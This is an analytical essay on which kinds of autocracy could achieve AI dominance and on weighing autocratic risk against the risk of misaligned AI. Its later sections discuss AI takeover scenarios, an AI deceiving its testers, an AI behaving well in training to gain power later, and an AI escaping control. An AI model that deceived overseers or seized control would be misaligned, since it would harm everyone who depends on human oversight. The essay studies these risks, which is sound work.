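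Stalin only needed to copy the atomic bomb, because a state can deter its enemies with a bomb no better than theirs. North Korea has also built a nuclear deterrent, despite its tiny economy. AI dominance, by contrast, requires a lead over everyone else. A regime that can catch up with great effort, a few years late, would not achieve it unless the leading country stopped or suffered a setback. Extremism therefore seems compatible with advanced technology but is a serious handicap in a race to be first.

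Dogma might also hinder a state more in AI than it did in rocketry. A fanatical government would want models that repeat its doctrine, and the essay suggests that these could lose to models trained to seek the truth. It also considers whether the doctrinal models might compartmentalise, as von Braun's superiors did, by professing the doctrine to users while reasoning accurately in private. The regime's technology would then remain competitive, but its AI would be deceiving it.

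The Nazis inherited Germany's strength in science. When they took power in 1933, Germans had won more Nobel Prizes in science than people of any other nation. An extremist movement that captures an advanced country can use its existing capabilities for years before the movement's ideology does much damage to them.

### Stolen and open models

A regime that cannot build a frontier model might steal one. North Korea has skilled hackers, who took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in a single theft in February 2025, according to the FBI. But a thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, and far more to improve it. Meanwhile, the original developer would keep working on the next version. Theft is most dangerous when the thief already has large data centres, which makes it a bigger concern with China than with North Korea.

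Companies can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training their own model on its answers, which developers call distillation. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba of doing this on an industrial scale, through thousands of unauthorised accounts. Distillation helps followers stay close to the leader but gives them little that the leader does not already have. 祁 expects that American companies' efforts to prevent distillation will make China rely more on its own chips and methods.

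Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a government doesn't have to steal them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Iran's government could use one to read intercepted messages or identify protesters. It could not gain AI dominance by doing so, because every other government can download the same model and most have more chips to run it on.

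### A democracy that becomes an autocracy

An autocrat who took control of the United States would inherit its lead in AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls democratic leadership in AI "fragile", partly because of the risk of such a takeover. It points to polarisation and declining trust in American institutions, and warns that a few companies, some with erratic leaders, hold the most advanced AI.

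Such a takeover could begin in the government or in a company. A president could use AI in place of officials and soldiers who refused to help him ignore a court or cancel an election. Or the head of a research programme could control the first superhuman AI and refuse to hand it over. If the AI could defeat the army, neither Congress nor the president could force him to.

Unlike Xi Jinping, a would-be American autocrat would have to overcome courts, state governments, an opposition that expects to win elections, and several competing AI companies. So far, no democracy as old and rich as the United States has become an autocracy, but that record is less reassuring once AI can help a leader overcome these obstacles.

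The resulting regime would probably be personalist, at least at first, because whoever removed the existing checks would have little reason to create new ones. Its aims are much harder to predict and could be kleptocratic, nationalist or religious. It would have far greater technical capacity than any existing regime of that kind.

### A rough ranking

The table orders types of autocracy by how plausibly each could achieve AI dominance, judging by conditions in late 2026.

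| Type | Most likely case | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental autocracy, increasingly personalist | China catches up and overtakes | Chips, money, a gap of several months or more |
| New personalist autocracy in a former democracy | A leader or company head seizes control of American AI | Courts, elections, officials, rival companies |
| Rentier monarchy | The Emirates or Saudi Arabia take over data centres on their territory | American control of chips, few frontier researchers |
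| Personalist autocracy with a weak technology sector | Russia steals a model | Chips, money, emigration |
| Theocracy or totalitarian state | Iran or North Korea steals a model | Almost everything |
| Revolutionary regime in a poor country | A new Khmer Rouge | Everything, including its own policies |

The order of the top two is close to a guess, because reasonable people disagree about every probability involved. Suppose the United States has an 85 per cent chance of leading when AI becomes powerful enough for dominance, and China has a 15 per cent chance. An autocratic United States is then a likelier leader than China if the chance of the United States becoming an autocracy by then is above about 18 per cent, since 0.18 × 0.85 is roughly 0.15.

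The lead of the top two over the rest is much more certain, because others would need years to acquire the necessary chips and money. Extreme regimes would most plausibly reach the frontier by taking over a country that is already there. Quite possibly, nobody will achieve AI dominance. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 74 per cent chance that several powers will share transformative AI.

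The ranking also assumes that AI dominance would come fairly soon. A country's technology and type of government can change greatly over a few decades. In 1928 Germany was a democracy with some of the world's best laboratories, and the Nazi party won 2.6 per cent of the vote, but by the end of 1933 the country was a Nazi dictatorship.

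## What goes wrong when all autocracies are averaged together?

Guinea has about 1 per cent of China's population and almost no AI industry, but most data sets on dictatorship give a year of Guinea the same weight as a year of China. Equal weighting is reasonable for research on how dictatorships work in general, but it is a poor way to estimate what would happen if an autocracy achieved AI dominance, because Guinea has practically no chance of doing so. The estimate should instead multiply the probability that each type of autocracy dominates, assuming that some autocracy does, by the value of the future if that type dominates, and then add up the results.

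### An invented example

In this table, a future with nobody in it is worth 0, and a flourishing and free one is worth 1. A negative value means it would be better if nobody existed. All the values and weights are invented. The last three columns show how much each type adds to the total.

| Type that dominates | Value | Equal weights | Weights of 90, 7, 2 and 1% | Same weights, revolutionary value of −100 |
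|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Kleptocratic | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Theocratic | −0.1 | −0.025 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Revolutionary | −5 | −1.25 | −0.05 | −1.00 |
| **Total** | | **about −1.1** | **about 0.32** | **about −0.63** |

With equal weights, autocratic dominance looks worse than an empty future, almost entirely because a new Khmer Rouge gets a one-in-four chance of leading the world in AI. Few people would defend that number, but anyone who pictures a mixture of Singapore, Zaire, Iran and Democratic Kampuchea when they hear "autocracy" is assuming something like it. The unequal weights better fit the evidence on which states could lead, and they make the total positive. They may still overstate the value of autocratic dominance, since an American who seized power would also be a leading candidate, and nobody knows which type of autocracy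 that would produce.

If a revolutionary regime's dominance is worth −100, a 1 per cent chance of it is enough to lower the expected value of an autocratic victory to about −0.63. Counting only the likeliest case would give about 0.4. The other three types together contribute 0.372, so the total becomes negative when the revolutionary value falls below about −37 (0.372 / 0.01 = 37.2).

Such numbers are easier to judge when restated as gambles. Suppose the choice is between an empty future and a gamble that ends in either a flourishing future or a revolutionary regime's permanent rule. Someone who values that rule at −5 should take the gamble if the chance of the bad result is below one in six. At −37 the chance would have to be below one in 38, and at −100 below one in 101.

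People can disagree about these values because they expect different things from the regime or weigh suffering against happiness differently. A regime that killed everyone would leave an empty future, which is worth 0 apart from the suffering along the way. A value of −100 therefore requires a regime that keeps enormous numbers of people, or other beings that can suffer, in misery for a very long time. Pol Pot's record makes it plausible that a regime like his would be murderous, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the regime would sustain misery on that scale.

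The weights are just as hard to estimate. If the revolutionary regime is valued at −100, cutting its probability from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and giving the difference to the developmental type raises the total from −0.63 to about 0.28. Nobody can forecast politics well enough to tell those two probabilities apart. The estimate would therefore have to be a range, and under some assumptions about the worst case that range runs from negative to positive.

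### Regimes that change before lock-in

A forecaster can observe a regime's type today, but the expected value depends on its type when its rule becomes permanent. Suppose a developmental autocracy has a 2 per cent chance of turning revolutionary before then. Developmental autocracies have 90 per cent of the weight, so this adds 1.8 percentage points to the 1 per cent from regimes that are already revolutionary, for a total of 2.8 per cent. With a revolutionary value of −5, the expected value falls from 0.32 to 0.22. It now turns negative when the revolutionary value is below about −13, instead of −37.

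Regimes also change in the other direction, as China did after Mao. But even if half of all revolutionary regimes became more moderate before lock-in, that category would shrink by only half a percentage point. The other group is ninety times as large, so a small rate of change there matters more than a large one among revolutionary regimes.

Is 2 per cent reasonable? Iran's economy grew very quickly under the shah in the 1960s and early 1970s, but a revolution overthrew him in 1979. A repeat in China seems unlikely, given how strong its police and party are. It is more plausible that a new or ageing leader would turn the existing state to more radical ends. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that moving from authoritarian to totalitarian rule is "comparatively easy", because the autocrat mainly has to strengthen the controls he already has.

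That argument covers only whether a leader could do it, and he would also have to want to. Senior officials would probably resist him. They did badly the last time a Chinese leader tried to revive a revolution. Even a totalitarian ruler might have no revolutionary aims and only want more control.

A risk of 0.2 per cent a year adds up to about 2 per cent over ten years and nearly 10 per cent over fifty. Today's type is therefore a fairly good guide to the type that would become permanent if lock-in is close, but it becomes less reliable the further off lock-in is.

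### Why averages of past atrocities mislead

The invented example depends heavily on one rare and terrible case, and real death tolls are also concentrated in a few events. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists 116 atrocities since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in all. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68 per cent. Those ten killed an average of 18 million people each, while the other 106 killed about 800,000 each. The average for the whole list is 2.3 million, which is not close to either group's average.

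The exact share depends on how historians divide events. The essay splits the Second World War into three entries, and merging them would concentrate the deaths even more. Many of the older death tolls are also rough estimates. But other counts are just as lopsided. In *20th Century Democide*, the political scientist Rummel lists fifteen regimes that each murdered at least a million people outside combat between 1900 and 1987. Six of them, five communist regimes and Nazi Germany, account for 84 per cent of the 151 million deaths.

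Rummel's totals are probably much too high. He attributes almost 40 million deaths to the Soviet labour camps, for example, whereas historians who have worked in the Soviet archives mostly arrive at a few million. His list is still useful for showing how totals differ from rates. The Soviet Union and China rank high on it partly because their populations were so large. The Khmer Rouge killed far fewer people, but by his estimate they killed 31 per cent of Cambodia's population in under four years, and no other regime on the list comes close to that rate. A state with AI dominance would have the whole world in its power, whatever the size of its own population, and killing a quarter of the people alive today would mean about two billion deaths. The rate is therefore a better guide than the total to what such a state might do.

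Wars follow a similar pattern. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), the median war between states since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million. On the paper's curve for larger wars, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one before. Most of the expected deaths therefore come from the very largest wars, including possible wars larger than any so far.

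An average of past events leaves out worse ones that haven't happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to correct for this using 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years, including the violence of Stalin's and Mao's governments against their own citizens. The tail of their data is so heavy that a standard curve implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no conflict can kill more people than exist. They therefore transformed the death tolls to remove the upper limit set by the world's population, fitted a curve to the result, and converted it back.

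They also scaled each toll to today's population. Among conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people on that scale, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths, and the corrected average was 36.9 million. With other cut-offs, the corrected figure was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded one. A later version of the analysis, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), says the true average is likely at least three times the recorded one.

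The correction assumes that the curve still holds well beyond anything on record. No conflict in the data killed more than 19 per cent of the world's population, so the part of the curve that matters most is extrapolated. Cirillo and Taleb tested how much errors in the records would matter. They deleted up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, thousands of times, and varied the death tolls between historians' lowest and highest estimates. The tail hardly changed. This is good evidence that poor records did not produce the result, but the future still may not resemble the past two thousand years.

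The problem would remain even if the records were perfect. There have been no dominant autocracies so far, but suppose that someone could observe fifty, drawn at random with the weights in the table, and that revolutionary dominance is worth −100. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of the fifty would be revolutionary, and their average value would then be about 0.38. If exactly one were revolutionary, the average would be about −1.6. The true figure is −0.63, and no sample of fifty could come close to it.

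### Different leaders, same type

Mao and Deng Xiaoping led the same party in the same one-party state. China's GDP per person grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and by 5.9 per cent a year after he died, according to *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005). If leaders differ this much within one regime, the value assigned to a type of autocracy is itself an average over very different leaders.

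China's recovery might have happened anyway. Most changes of leader don't help test this, because coups and elections often happen when the economy is already in trouble. Jones and Olken therefore studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is unlikely to depend on the economy. They found 57 of these deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough economic data. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, and checked whether the change was large by that country's usual standards.

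Growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The figure was 2.1 points among the 29 autocrats, but they found no clear effect among the 22 leaders of democracies. The effect disappeared when they moved the dates of the deaths back five or six years, as it should if the deaths caused the changes.

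An effect of 2.1 points is more than twice the 0.94-point gap between institutionalised and personalist autocracies in Blattman and colleagues' raw data. For growth, at least, knowing who rules may therefore be more useful than knowing the type of regime. Successors were not reliably better, since growth rose by only 0.4 points on average after an autocrat's death. Mozambique was one of the countries that improved. Its economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986, as his successor turned to markets and made peace with the rebels.

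The type of regime seems to affect how much the leader matters. Jones and Olken found that leaders strongly affected growth among autocrats who ruled without political parties, but found no effect among those whose countries had parties. These groups contained only nine and fifteen leaders respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Easterly doubts that individual autocrats explain much of the variation in growth, and considers their effect too small and short-lived to account for growth miracles.

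There is also little evidence here about the harms that would matter most under AI dominance. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders died, but wars are so rare that the study could have missed a real change.

Differences between leaders bring the problem of rare disasters back inside each type. In the example, a developmental autocracy's dominance is worth 0.4. Suppose that one developmental ruler in 200 would use it as badly as the worst revolutionary, at −100, and that the other 199 are still worth 0.4. The average for the type is then

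0.995 × 0.4 − 0.005 × 100 = −0.10

The type of autocracy that looks safest now has a negative expected value, even though 199 of its 200 rulers would do reasonably well. A party that could remove the other one in time would be extremely valuable, as long as the AI did not obey only him.

### The case for lumping

Dividing autocracies into types can leave few cases in each type. Levitsky and Way count only twenty revolutionary regimes since 1900, and most of those governed poor countries that had just been through a war. Splitting these regimes again by ideology or source of income may leave an average that describes only three or four governments. A single average for all autocracies is crude, but it is based on hundreds of regimes.

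Data sets also disagree about which type a regime belongs to, and they can miss large changes within a type. Wilson (2014), in *A Discreet Critique of Discrete Regime Type Data*, compared three widely used classifications. The Somoza family ruled Nicaragua for over forty years. One data set classifies the country as military under the father, civilian under his elder son, and military again under the younger son, because only the elder son wasn't a general. Geddes's data set classifies it as personalist throughout. The third, which starts in 1972, classifies it as a limited multiparty system. In Brazil, the generals closed Congress and imposed censorship in 1968, but none of the three data sets records a change, because the country was a military regime before and after.

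These disagreements affect results. Wilson repeated a study of which autocracies are most prone to civil conflict, changing only the classification. With one data set, multiparty autocracies were more at risk than single-party ones. With an extended version of Geddes's data set, personalist and hybrid regimes were more at risk than party-based ones. With the third, no type stood out. In the analysis based on Geddes's categories, removing five of the 2,814 observations made military regimes differ significantly from party-based ones. Wilson wants researchers to choose a classification that measures what their theory is about, rather than give up on types or treat the data sets as interchangeable.

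South Korea is a standard example of developmental autocracy, but some of the growth that people credit to Park Chung Hee's dictatorship happened while he was facing contested elections. Park took power in a coup in 1961, then won a presidential election in 1963 that observers at the time considered generally democratic. He won two more, of declining quality, before he declared martial law in 1972. The Loop's *Before categorising autocracies, we need to count them accurately* finds that six data sets classify these years inconsistently.

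The most serious objection to sorting autocracies into types is that people use the types to excuse governments they like. In 1979 the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick argued that traditional autocracies were less repressive than revolutionary ones and more likely to liberalise. She became Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, and the distinction helped his administration justify warmer relations with Argentina's junta, which had murdered thousands of its citizens. She was right that revolutionaries had done some of the worst killing. But most of the communist governments of eastern Europe, which she had thought unlikely to reform themselves, gave way to elected ones within about a decade.

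Easterly suspects that the idea of the benevolent autocrat is popular partly because it is politically convenient. He cites Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Meles Zenawi of Ethiopia as rulers who often receive the label. Their economies grew quickly in the 2000s, but so did those of autocracies in general between 2003 and 2008, and admirers seldom account for that. Companies have similar incentives in AI. One that wants to sell chips to a Gulf monarchy has a reason to call it developmental, and one that wants subsidies to beat China has a reason to talk about China as if it were North Korea.

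So lumping autocracies together can serve an interest too, and it still involves difficult judgments about how to weight the cases, which a single average hides. Statisticians can partly correct for small groups by starting from the average for all autocracies and moving towards a type's own record only as far as the number of cases justifies. That would stop anyone from reading too much into four theocracies, but it can't account for disasters that haven't happened yet.

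Excuses for friendly autocracies are harder to prevent. It would help to drop the flattering labels and ask the same factual questions about friends and rivals, such as who could remove the leader this year. Saudi Arabia is an American partner and China is America's main competitor, but in both countries far fewer people could remove the leader now than in 2010.

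## Does the type of autocracy change the comparison with misaligned AI?

An American AI company that skips six months of safety testing becomes less likely to lose its lead to China but more likely to build a system nobody can control. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how bad each outcome would be. Writers on this question disagree even about which is worse, partly because they imagine different kinds of rulers.

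### Davidson's case for an AI takeover

Davidson prefers an AI takeover to a human one partly because of how people and AIs acquire their values. In Forethought's version of his essay, he argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and that ordinary life still does because nobody can watch everything a person does or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI much more closely and choose what to reward. When Davidson first published the argument in January 2025, he thought AI models were already more patient, honest and selfless than people.

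The comparison, though, should be between an AI that has seized the world and a person who has, as Davidson makes it, because the average AI or person would not do so. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system obedient. It would be weaker evidence that they had given it bad values, since an AI might care about human welfare and still decide to take charge. A person who took over would probably be far more ruthless than most people. In the original post, which Forethought later revised, Davidson conceded that an AI is more likely than a human to have values so alien that it would do nothing worthwhile.

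He pictures a self-obsessed ruler with a small group around him, such as an American president or company head who uses AI to abolish every check on his power. The argument applies much less to the Chinese Communist Party, whose leaders could achieve AI dominance without first seizing power at home.

Davidson also doubts his own premise. He expects future models to get most of their later training from tasks, such as writing software, in which a program rewards them for results. They might then learn to hate wasting time or to ignore anything irrelevant to the task. An AI with such drives could use the world's resources for something of little value to people, though it would have no particular reason to be cruel.

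A commenter on Forethought's essay took this doubt further, expecting developers to reward models for results much more, as OpenAI had done with o1. The commenter thought this would make good values much harder to instil, though Davidson would be right if developers relied on teaching models to predict text, plus a little training in good behaviour. Someone replied that developers could still control an AI's values by choosing its training data.

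Others doubt that the models of early 2025 were really nice. One argues that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, only plays a kind character described by its training and instructions, and that the AI behind the character could also play a cruel one. Someone replies that if a system plays the same role in every relevant situation, that role is what the system is. But people would never have observed the model in a situation like having just taken over the world, so its past behavior might not predict what it would do then.

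### Why his critics prefer a human ruler

Several commenters on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay think human values are safer than those of a misaligned AI. One points out that systems trained with rewards often learn a different goal from the one their developers intended. A system meant to identify tumours, for example, learned to identify rulers. In more complex systems, the goal might be something people can't describe. Another argues that a capable AI with almost any goal would behave well during training to gain power later, so good behaviour reveals little about its goal.

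Critics also think extinction is more likely under misaligned AI. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, but an AI could cause extinction as a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal. One commenter lists the advantages of "Stalin over Clippy" (an imagined AI that cares only about making paperclips): a human ruler has to sleep, wants other people's approval and will eventually die, and his descendants may be kinder. Someone replies that a ruler with superhuman AI might not need sleep and might never die.

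Despite the name, the ruler the critics describe is a fairly ordinary tyrant who wants something from other people, a description that fits Mobutu better than Pol Pot.

The comparison may depend mainly on how hard it is to give an AI good values. If it is easy, an AI that takes over will probably have values close to what its developers intended, but if it is hard, the AI's values could be almost anything. One commenter says that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where alignment barely fails with worlds where it barely succeeds. An AI whose developers nearly succeeded is more likely to retain some human values than a typical misaligned AI.

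### Fanatics and "authoritarians"

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that the worst futures may come from fanatics with intent-aligned AI rather than from misaligned AI. Most misaligned AIs would have no use for human suffering, but the theocrat in the essay's example might want it for its own sake. Solving alignment would not stop him. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* points out that any method that could direct an AI towards universal flourishing could also direct it towards anything else.

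Tetraspace's blog post *Alignment to Evil* discusses "authoritarians" in general, meaning anyone with the army and police to take over an AI project. Tetraspace imagines that governments have stopped research on superhuman AI and asks what happens when they restart it. Tetraspace considers whether it might be better for the world to end than for an authoritarian to capture the restarted project, calls the idea "awfully galaxy-brained" (too clever to trust), and leaves the decision to people in the future. Tetraspace also notes that a worldwide halt would need China's agreement, and that a condition of "no authoritarians" would make that agreement impossible.

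Preferring the end of the world makes sense only if the ruler's dominance would be worse than an empty future. That is plausible for a ruler like Pol Pot, but much less so for a government that wants its citizens to be rich and obedient.

### The exchange rate between the two risks

Let a free and flourishing future be worth 1, misaligned AI 0, and an autocracy's dominance V. If m is the probability of misaligned AI, a is the probability of autocratic dominance, and every other future is free, the expected value is

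E = (1 − m − a) × 1 + m × 0 + a × V = 1 − m − a × (1 − V)

Each extra point of misalignment risk costs 0.01, and each point less of autocratic risk gains 0.01 × (1 − V). Accepting one extra point of misalignment risk therefore pays only if it cuts the risk of autocratic dominance by more than

1 / (1 − V)

points. The table applies this to the invented values used earlier. The last column shows the most misalignment risk worth adding to eliminate a 15 per cent chance of that autocracy's dominance.

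| Autocracy | V | Cut needed per extra point of misalignment risk | Most risk worth adding to eliminate a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 0.4 | 1.67 points | 9 points |
| Kleptocratic | 0.2 | 1.25 points | 12 points |
| Theocratic | −0.1 | 0.91 points | 16.5 points |
| Revolutionary | −5 | 0.17 points | 90 points |
| Average of all four | −1.125 | 0.47 points | 32 points |

A race with China mainly reduces the chance of Chinese dominance and does little to reduce the chance of dominance by a new Khmer Rouge. If China is a developmental autocracy worth 0.4, someone who uses the average value of all four types will accept about three and a half times as much misalignment risk as they should to beat it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.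 Such a risk could look reasonable to someone using the average value. With a value of 0.4, even 10 percentage points of added misalignment risk would be too much to accept in order to eliminate a 15 per cent chance of Chinese dominance.

Whether V is above or below the value of misaligned AI matters more than its exact value. For any V above 0, the required cut is more than one point, so people who value Chinese dominance at 0.01 and at 0.4 should both refuse a one-for-one trade. But a small chance of a terrible leader can make V negative. If one developmental ruler in 200 had a value of −100, the average for the type would fall to about −0.1 and the required cut to 0.91 points.

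### Misaligned AI is a mixed category too

Some people might survive a takeover by misaligned AI, although setting its value at 0 treats it as an empty future. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. An AI might kill people to make its takeover easier, or destroy their environment by building industry across the planet. Keeping them alive would probably delay that construction by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so an AI that cared even very slightly about humans might spare them.

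A commenter objects that a billionth of those resources could still be an entire galaxy. Someone who likes peaches far more than apples doesn't spend 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples, and an AI might likewise use everything for what it wants most. The post's reply is that its claim concerns an AI willing to give up that small share, and that people often show this kind of restraint. Any survivors would still have no power over their future.

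If misaligned AI is worth M, the required cut becomes

(1 − M) / (1 − V)

| Value of misaligned AI (M) | Developmental (V = 0.4) | Revolutionary (V = −5) | Average of all four (V = −1.125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 points | 0.08 points | 0.24 points |
| 0.2 | 1.33 points | 0.13 points | 0.38 points |
| 0 | 1.67 points | 0.17 points | 0.47 points |
| −1 | 3.33 points | 0.33 points | 0.94 points |

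Davidson's view fits the top row, where a misaligned AI with fairly good values is better than even a developmental autocracy. A 1 per cent chance that misaligned AI is as bad as −100 is enough to produce the bottom row, if it is otherwise worth 0. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes one way this could happen. An AI that wanted to please a religious fanatic might build a hell to make his scripture come true, even if nobody told it to. The type of regime that trains an AI can therefore affect what the AI does even after the regime loses control of it.

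Developers could also try to raise M. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* suggests that some good traits might be about as easy to train as obedience. An AI that escaped control would then be less likely to have terrible values.

### Would Chinese AI be worse than American AI?

Arguments about China often combine the chance that it loses control of its AI with what it would do if it kept control. In the discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one commenter attributes roughly two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese victory to a higher risk of AI takeover and three-fifths to a worse future if there is no takeover. Another complains that the same people give different reasons to different audiences.

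The essay *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* predicts that most people under Chinese dominance would live fairly well. The party might tolerate more dissent if drones could stop any violent revolt, though the author admits that entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed in this way. The greater loss would be in moral progress, such as growing concern for animals, which the author thinks is more likely in a liberal society. Taiwan's record suggests that this difference comes from China's political system rather than its culture.

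One commenter slightly prefers Chinese dominance, partly because they think belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West. A researcher behind the survey on creating hell replies that Chinese respondents endorsed such punishment more often than Americans did.

Commenters on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* also disagree about who would share the gains. One doubts that Xi would be generous, because he has criticised "welfarism", his term for handouts that make people lazy, whereas American voters could elect a government that redistributed wealth if AI took their jobs. Another thinks foreigners would do better under America, because "America First" is at least controversial among American intellectuals, while people this commenter met in China could hardly imagine a country having any other policy.

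A dispute over *China Derangement Syndrome* is about whether China would expand at all. China's defenders emphasise that it has not attacked distant countries. A critic replies that a state could conquer much of the world by attacking one neighbour at a time.

These arguments make it plausible that Chinese dominance would be better than an empty future and much worse than a free one. We learn less from them about how often anyone faces that choice. As one participant in both LessWrong discussions points out, the realistic question is usually whether China gets advanced AI six to twelve months after America or three to six months after. A policy that changes only this delay may barely reduce the risk of Chinese dominance.

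### Would a controlling party control its AI?

A party that tolerates no rivals has a strong reason to fear an AI that could become a rival. China's government can already overrule any Chinese AI company. It has also turned down American chips to build up its own industry, which suggests that it will accept somewhat slower AI development to keep control. On this argument, the more obsessed the party is with keeping power, the better it would guard against rogue AI.

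But officials who want control may still fail to notice that they are losing it. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials reported huge harvests while peasants starved. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. A Chinese engineer who saw an AI deceiving its testers could tell his superiors, but they might have already promised Beijing that the AI was safe. If he told the public, he would probably be punished. American engineers can also go to journalists, courts or Congress, although American companies keep much of their research secret too.

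China also seems to have fewer researchers working on how to control superhuman AI. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asks where to find China's equivalents of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and of the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. Someone replies with a 2024 Concordia AI report showing that Chinese experts do discuss AI safety, including the risk of extinction, though less prominently than Americans do.

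Personalist rule probably makes the problem worse, since fewer people can safely contradict the leader. Tetraspace argues that a ruler who fires people for bad news about alignment will lose control of the AI and die with everyone else. But Stalin did listen to his nuclear physicists. Tetraspace also worries that capable people might serve a tyrant loyally because they fear an incompetent replacement would destroy the world. They could then give him exactly the AI he wanted.

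If a regime would lose control with probability q, its lead in AI is worth

(1 − q) × V + q × M

If M is 0, incompetence makes a developmental autocracy's lead worse but a revolutionary regime's lead less bad, because an empty future is better than the revolutionary regime's rule.

Differences in control also affect whether America should race. Suppose America has an 85 per cent chance of leading, and that it would lose control of its AI 20 per cent of the time and China 30 per cent. Racing raises America's chance of leading to 95 per cent but makes each country 10 percentage points more likely to lose control. The risk of misaligned AI then rises from 21.5 to 30.5 per cent, while the risk of Chinese dominance falls from 10.5 to 3 per cent. Racing therefore cuts the risk of Chinese dominance by 0.83 points for each point it adds to the risk of misaligned AI. If Chinese dominance is worth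 0.4, the cut would have to be at least 1.67 points to justify racing. Someone who used the average value of all four types would require only 0.47 points, and would wrongly conclude that America should race.

The real cut might be even smaller. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If China sped up as much as America did, both countries would take on extra risk, and America's chance of leading might not change at all.

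### Would a democracy with superhuman AI stay one?

The exchange rate is based on the assumption that preventing autocratic dominance leads to a free future. But an American president or company head who controlled superhuman AI could ignore voters as easily as Xi could. In Wilbin's summary of an interview, the computer scientist David Duvenaud calls liberal democracy a historical "aberration". He thinks it arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily, a need that AI could remove.

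To include this doubt, let d be the probability that a democracy with AI dominance becomes an autocracy, and U the value of that autocracy. An American lead without misaligned AI is then worth

F = (1 − d) × 1 + d × U

and the required cut becomes

(F − M) / (F − V)

If M and U are both 0 and democracy has a 30 per cent chance of failing, F is 0.7. The required cut for a developmental autocracy then rises from 1.67 to 2.33 points, because the American alternative is worth less. It rises to 5 points if democracy has a 50 per cent chance of failing. For a revolutionary regime, the required cut falls from 0.17 to 0.12 points at F = 0.7, because its rule would still be far worse than either misaligned AI or an uncertain American future.

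Davidson's ruthless individual is a likely kind of American autocrat, so U could well be negative. If U is −1, a 30 per cent chance of such a ruler reduces F to 0.4, which is also the value of Chinese dominance in the example. It would then not be worth accepting any extra misalignment risk to stop China.

A defender of the American lead can reply that 30 per cent is too high. Courts, elections and rival companies give Americans more chances to stop a would-be dictator than the Chinese have. Developers could also train AI to refuse orders to overthrow the constitution. But if nobody could order the AI to abandon this rule, its developers would also find it harder to correct any mistakes they had made, which would add to the risk of misalignment.
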